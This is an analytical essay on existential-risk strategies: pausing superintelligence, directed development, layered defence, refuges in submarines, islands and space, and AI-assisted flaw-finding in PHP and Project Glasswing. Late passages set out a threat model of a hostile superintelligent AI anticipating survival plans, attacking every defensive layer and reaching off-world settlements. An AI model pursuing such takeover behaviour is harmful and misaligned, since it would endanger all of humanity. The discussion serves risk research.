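*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to slow research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

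A pause also needs a way to end. A commentary from the National University of Singapore complains that Anthropic's authors admit a credible pause must specify what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would judge, but don't specify any of these themselves. Safety research results like those of Chen and colleagues could be among the conditions for ending a pause, but not the only one, because they cover only the failures that somebody has measured.

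### Rivals who carry on

Any halt also has to stop people who would rather continue, and a complete ban might require force. In 2002 Bostrom asked whether most countries would be safer if they banned a destructive nanotechnology while a few less scrupulous ones kept developing it. He was prepared to use force against a country that refused to regulate it if failing to act would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

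By Sandberg's criteria, the case for banning AI is mixed. Training the most powerful models takes large, expensive data centres that are hard to hide. This counts in favour of Sanders's earlier call for a moratorium on expanding them, which his Senate office publicised in *'Slow this thing down'*. But a great many people want AI, and no single authority can decide for all of them.

Even well-meaning developers might build a harmful system by mistake. Suppose 50 laboratories each consider building a system that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

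Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, and points out that it becomes a blessing when the project is good. If 50 funders each have a 5% chance of recognising a valuable safety project, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 92%. Speeding up safety work therefore doesn't require the near-universal agreement that holding back capability work does. This is a good reason to start with safety work, which a single funder can begin right away. But as the invented figures show, safety work may not be enough if automated research speeds up capability work as well.

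### Deciding what counts as good

Directed development also requires predicting what a technology will do, and such predictions have a poor record. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it in developing the stealth bomber.

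Sandberg, who tells both stories, replies that some predictions are much easier than others. Long before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell they would be more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Making a dangerous virus more transmissible is also plainly risky. In such cases the danger comes from the technology's defining feature.

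Nielsen is more doubtful, because informed people disagree even about what counts as defence. A shield against nuclear missiles, for example, might make a country more willing to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help against other dangers, such as nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would count that as reducing risk. He suggests that independent evaluators with different backgrounds should regularly reconsider each judgement. This would help correct mistakes, but it would come too late for a technology that spread before the second review.

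The evaluators also need to agree on what they are aiming for, since nobody can direct development towards good uses without deciding what those are. In his 2017 article, Green allows that people can debate which technologies are good but calls this "a separate debate", and it is hard to see how it can be. The Church whose record he describes has condemned weapons, but also the contraceptive pill and in vitro fertilisation, which many couples who have had a child through it consider one of the best things medicine has done.

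A year later Green gave a more useful answer about AI, at least on safety. He wrote that no one person will decide whether AI is safe, and that the decision will emerge from the interplay of managers, engineers, consumers, voters, officials, courts and insurers. This describes a free society fairly well, but managers and engineers usually act before the others, and courts can do little after an extinction.

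Directing technology becomes easier if the aim is only to prevent catastrophes. Sandberg observes that people often disagree less about what makes things safer than about whether a technology is good. A bishop and a fertility doctor will probably never agree about embryos, but both would welcome a sensor that detected a new virus early. With this narrower aim, directed development would still cover the extinction risks that led Green to propose it, and people could settle their other disagreements about technology through ordinary politics.

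## Preparing for disaster and recovery

Containment and directed development are meant to prevent a catastrophe. Green's third strategy, defensive adaptation, is to prepare in case they fail. People get ready to respond to a disaster by stopping it from spreading, and to recover from it by rebuilding.

This strategy needs less foresight and less agreement than the other two because it assumes that prevention has failed. A shelter with several years of food would be useful after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, so its builders don't have to know which is coming. A country can also build one without its rivals' cooperation.

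### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term recovery impossible. Green's first two strategies belong to prevention, and his third, defensive adaptation, covers response and resilience.

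A catastrophe has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that prevention fails 10% of the time, response 20% and resilience 50%. If the layers are independent, the risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. Resilience is no better than a coin toss here, but it still halves the risk.

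Halving any of the three numbers halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending money on whichever is easiest to halve. People can do little between a large asteroid's impact and the global damage, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most risks, each layer becomes harder to improve as spending on it grows, so a large budget should cover all three.

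Multiplying separate failure rates underestimates the risk when one cause can defeat several layers. Suppose half of the failures of prevention come from a world war that also wrecks governments, hospitals and farms, so that response and resilience are certain to fail. The war alone then brings a 5% risk of extinction. Other catastrophes, in which response and resilience still fail 20% and 50% of the time, add only 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example on a smaller scale, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra flights there, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

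### Rising seas

In Green's example of the rising sea, cutting emissions is mitigation and building flood defences is adaptation. In *Risk*, Green adds that people must also remove carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by burying charcoal in the soil as people in the Amazon did long ago. The world also needs flood defences, because the sea has already risen just under a foot in about a century and some further damage is unavoidable. Around San Francisco Bay, the alternatives to a dam would also be expensive. They are hundreds of miles of levees or a "managed retreat", which means abandoning property to the water.

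Mitigation and adaptation also help different people. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide helps every coast a little, but a wall protects only the people behind it, so a society that relies on adaptation will tend to protect those who can pay for it. The Marshall Islands average less than six feet above sea level. Green writes that the American military base there simply builds its seawall higher. A photograph with his essay shows a 13-year-old boy on the wall that protects his family's home, and the boy's parents say the water still breaks into their yard at high tide.

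### Submarines and islands

Green's later work on adaptation is mostly about refuges, where a few people could survive a disaster that killed almost everyone else. He wrote two papers on them with Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Russia.

Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), propose using nuclear submarines as refuges, since they already make their own oxygen and fresh water. The cheapest version, at between $1 million and $100 million, would keep military submarines in service but stock them with seeds, tools and books, and add more women to the crews so that survivors could start a new population. Converting a retired submarine into a full-time refuge would cost up to about $1 billion, and a fleet of about ten purpose-built submarines would cost around $100 billion.

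An American Ohio-class submarine has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes each. If supplies replaced the missiles, and each person used 5 kg a day, they would last

(24 × 59,000) ÷ (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days,

or five years. That is also about the longest a submarine can go without an overhaul in port. Turchin and Green think such a refuge could outlast an engineered pandemic, radioactive fallout, a short period of extreme heat, or the impact of an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide. It would not help against runaway global warming or self-replicating nanotechnology. They put the chance that submarines would save humanity at between 1% and 10%, depending on the disaster.

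Recovery would take much longer than five years. Genetic evidence suggests that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas, so one crew might be enough to rebuild the population, though an accident could easily wipe out such a small group. Even in the best case, Turchin and Green expect the population to take nearly 300 years to reach one million.

Beckstead (2015) was more sceptical about building refuges, since government shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. He also argued that most catastrophes are either too small to require a refuge or too large for one to help. Turchin and Green answer with a rough calculation about asteroids. Those 10 km wide are 30 times rarer than those 1 km wide, and those 100 km wide are 30 times rarer again. Out of 931 impacts, about 900 would leave many survivors even without refuges, 30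 would be of a size where submarines could help, and one would kill everyone even with them.

This answer is better than it first appears, because the 3% of impacts in which refuges would matter are 30 of the 31 that threaten extinction. However, the answer depends on larger disasters being much rarer than smaller ones, which is true of asteroids but may not be true of a virus designed to kill as many people as possible.

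*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2019) discusses islands as refuges from slower and less violent disasters. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 flu because they enforced a strict quarantine. Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, is one of Turchin and Green's favourite sites. It is 3,000 km from Réunion and has no airport. It has 3,000 sheep and about 45 residents, who live at a scientific station. But it has no large trees, so survivors without materials for a ship might never be able to leave.

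New Zealand would be harder to quarantine but much better for recovery, because it could probably maintain mid-20th-century technology. Turchin and Green worry that survivors elsewhere would live by looting, which is easier than making things, and would lose the skills they needed to rebuild. An island with working universities could preserve those skills.

*No Place to Hide*, a study of seven kinds of catastrophe including nuclear war, pandemics and volcanic eruptions, found nowhere on Earth that is resilient against all seven. Australia did best, but even Australia would need international trade. Turchin and Green recommend combining an island refuge with a bunker and a submarine. This makes sense because the submarine might survive a tsunami that flooded the island.

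### Settling space

Green also wants refuges on other planets, which he calls "the ultimate insurance policy against disaster" in *Remarks by Brian Green*, a talk from February 2016. He starts from Jonas's claim that humanity's first duty is to exist, since without people there is no morality. One self-sustaining settlement elsewhere would keep humanity going if everyone on Earth died, so he concludes that people should build one. He also thinks they should hurry, because debris in orbit or another setback could cut off access to space. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why we Should Terraform the Galaxy* quotes him as saying that "rapid space settlement is necessary".

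The first step of this argument is weak, because morality may need people, but it doesn't follow that people have a duty to keep morality going. Still, we have other good reasons to want humanity to survive, and most of them would support a backup settlement if it worked.

Making a space refuge self-sustaining is the hard part. The International Space Station cost more than $100 billion and, according to Turchin and Green, can support six people for three months. They estimate that a refuge in space would cost at least $1 trillion, and that its residents would eventually have to return to Earth. In their island paper, they suggest practising on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, which already has a small simulated Mars base. The air there is breathable, so if people can't build a self-sustaining town on the island, they certainly can't build one on Mars.

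Green calls reducing risks on Earth "also absolutely vital" and doesn't offer space as a substitute. He thinks those risks are getting worse, though, despite decades of effort.

### Repairing software

Adaptation already works, at least in part, against some limited dangers from AI. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. Researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but its maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them, as Whittaker explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026). In August 2026, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to help find a way to take over computers running PHP.

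A small group then spent about ten weeks secretly preparing a repair that changed around 200 files, according to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Word leaked in October, and Calif made things worse by accidentally publishing a video of its own attack. PHP released emergency fixes, and organisations around the world rushed to install them. Whittaker concluded that the world had largely avoided mass hacks. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to judge after a successful response, because nobody sees the attacks it prevented.

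Prevention had failed in this case, since the bugs had been in PHP for more than a decade. The response worked largely because the defenders had a ten-week head start, which they would not have had if criminals had found the attack first.

Finding a flaw early helps only if someone repairs it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives partners a powerful model to search important software for flaws. Seven months later, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings, but maintainers had fixed only 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), whose count Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 of these findings since September, but only 15 of the fixes.

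These figures make the repairs look worse than they are. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the public record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. Many of the findings also still need checking. Anthropic said in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Still, the 217 fixes are less than 4% of even those 6,000. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still have to check the reports and get the repairs made.

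### When the danger can plan

Unlike a software flaw, a hostile AI system more capable than people would react to attempts to fix it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an "agency risk", in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody and can anticipate their plans for survival. It is also an extreme case of a common cause of failure, because the same opponent could attack every layer of defence. If response and resilience each had a 95% chance of failing against it, the risk of extinction would be about 90% of the chance that such a system appeared, so humanity's safety would depend almost entirely on prevention.

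Some AI disasters would be easier to survive. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus that makes an army's drones attack everyone. People on a remote island without robots could wait until the drones ran out of fuel and ammunition. Hunting down small groups that posed no threat might also take more resources than a hostile AI would be willing to use, at least for a while. But the submarine paper classes a malicious superintelligence as a disaster that no submarine would survive.

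In his 2017 article on the Church, Green wrote that nowhere on Earth is remote enough to be a refuge from some risks, including AI, and that refuges off the planet are "the next step". He compared them to the remote monasteries that preserved civilisation in dark times.

A settlement on Mars would probably not be remote enough either. It might survive an AI disaster that stayed on Earth, but an AI that had defeated everyone on Earth could presumably use their rockets and radio transmitters to reach it, and the settlers would depend on computers for breathable air. Green and Turchin accept in their paper on islands that even a ship travelling to another star could not outrun a dangerous AI. The settlement would also have to become self-sufficient before such an AI existed, which could take many decades.

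Turchin and Green call refuges only a "Plan B" and conclude that safe AI and international cooperation would do more good. They are right when the threat is an AI of this kind.

### Whether protection encourages risk

A backup plan can make people careless. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that discussing ways to engineer the climate may discourage countries from cutting emissions. Similarly, a government that expected a Mars colony to survive a disaster on Earth might accept more risk from AI.

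In the earlier illustration, suppose refuges cut the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction from 50% to 25%, but the confidence they give people raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 20%. The risk of extinction would still be 1% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25), and humanity would suffer twice as many catastrophes.

Turchin replies that people should prepare every line of defence at the same time and turn to the backup only when prevention fails. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the temptation to relax. A better reply is that most refuges, such as a submarine with room for 155 people, are too small to give the other 8 billion a reason to relax.

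The temptation is stronger for anyone with a place on the submarine. Turchin and Green mention reports of billionaires building shelters in New Zealand, and warn that dictators could pay for private submarines. They would prefer their proposed submarine to have a crew from rival powers and perhaps sail under the United Nations flag. Denying places to anyone who makes decisions about dangerous technology would also help.
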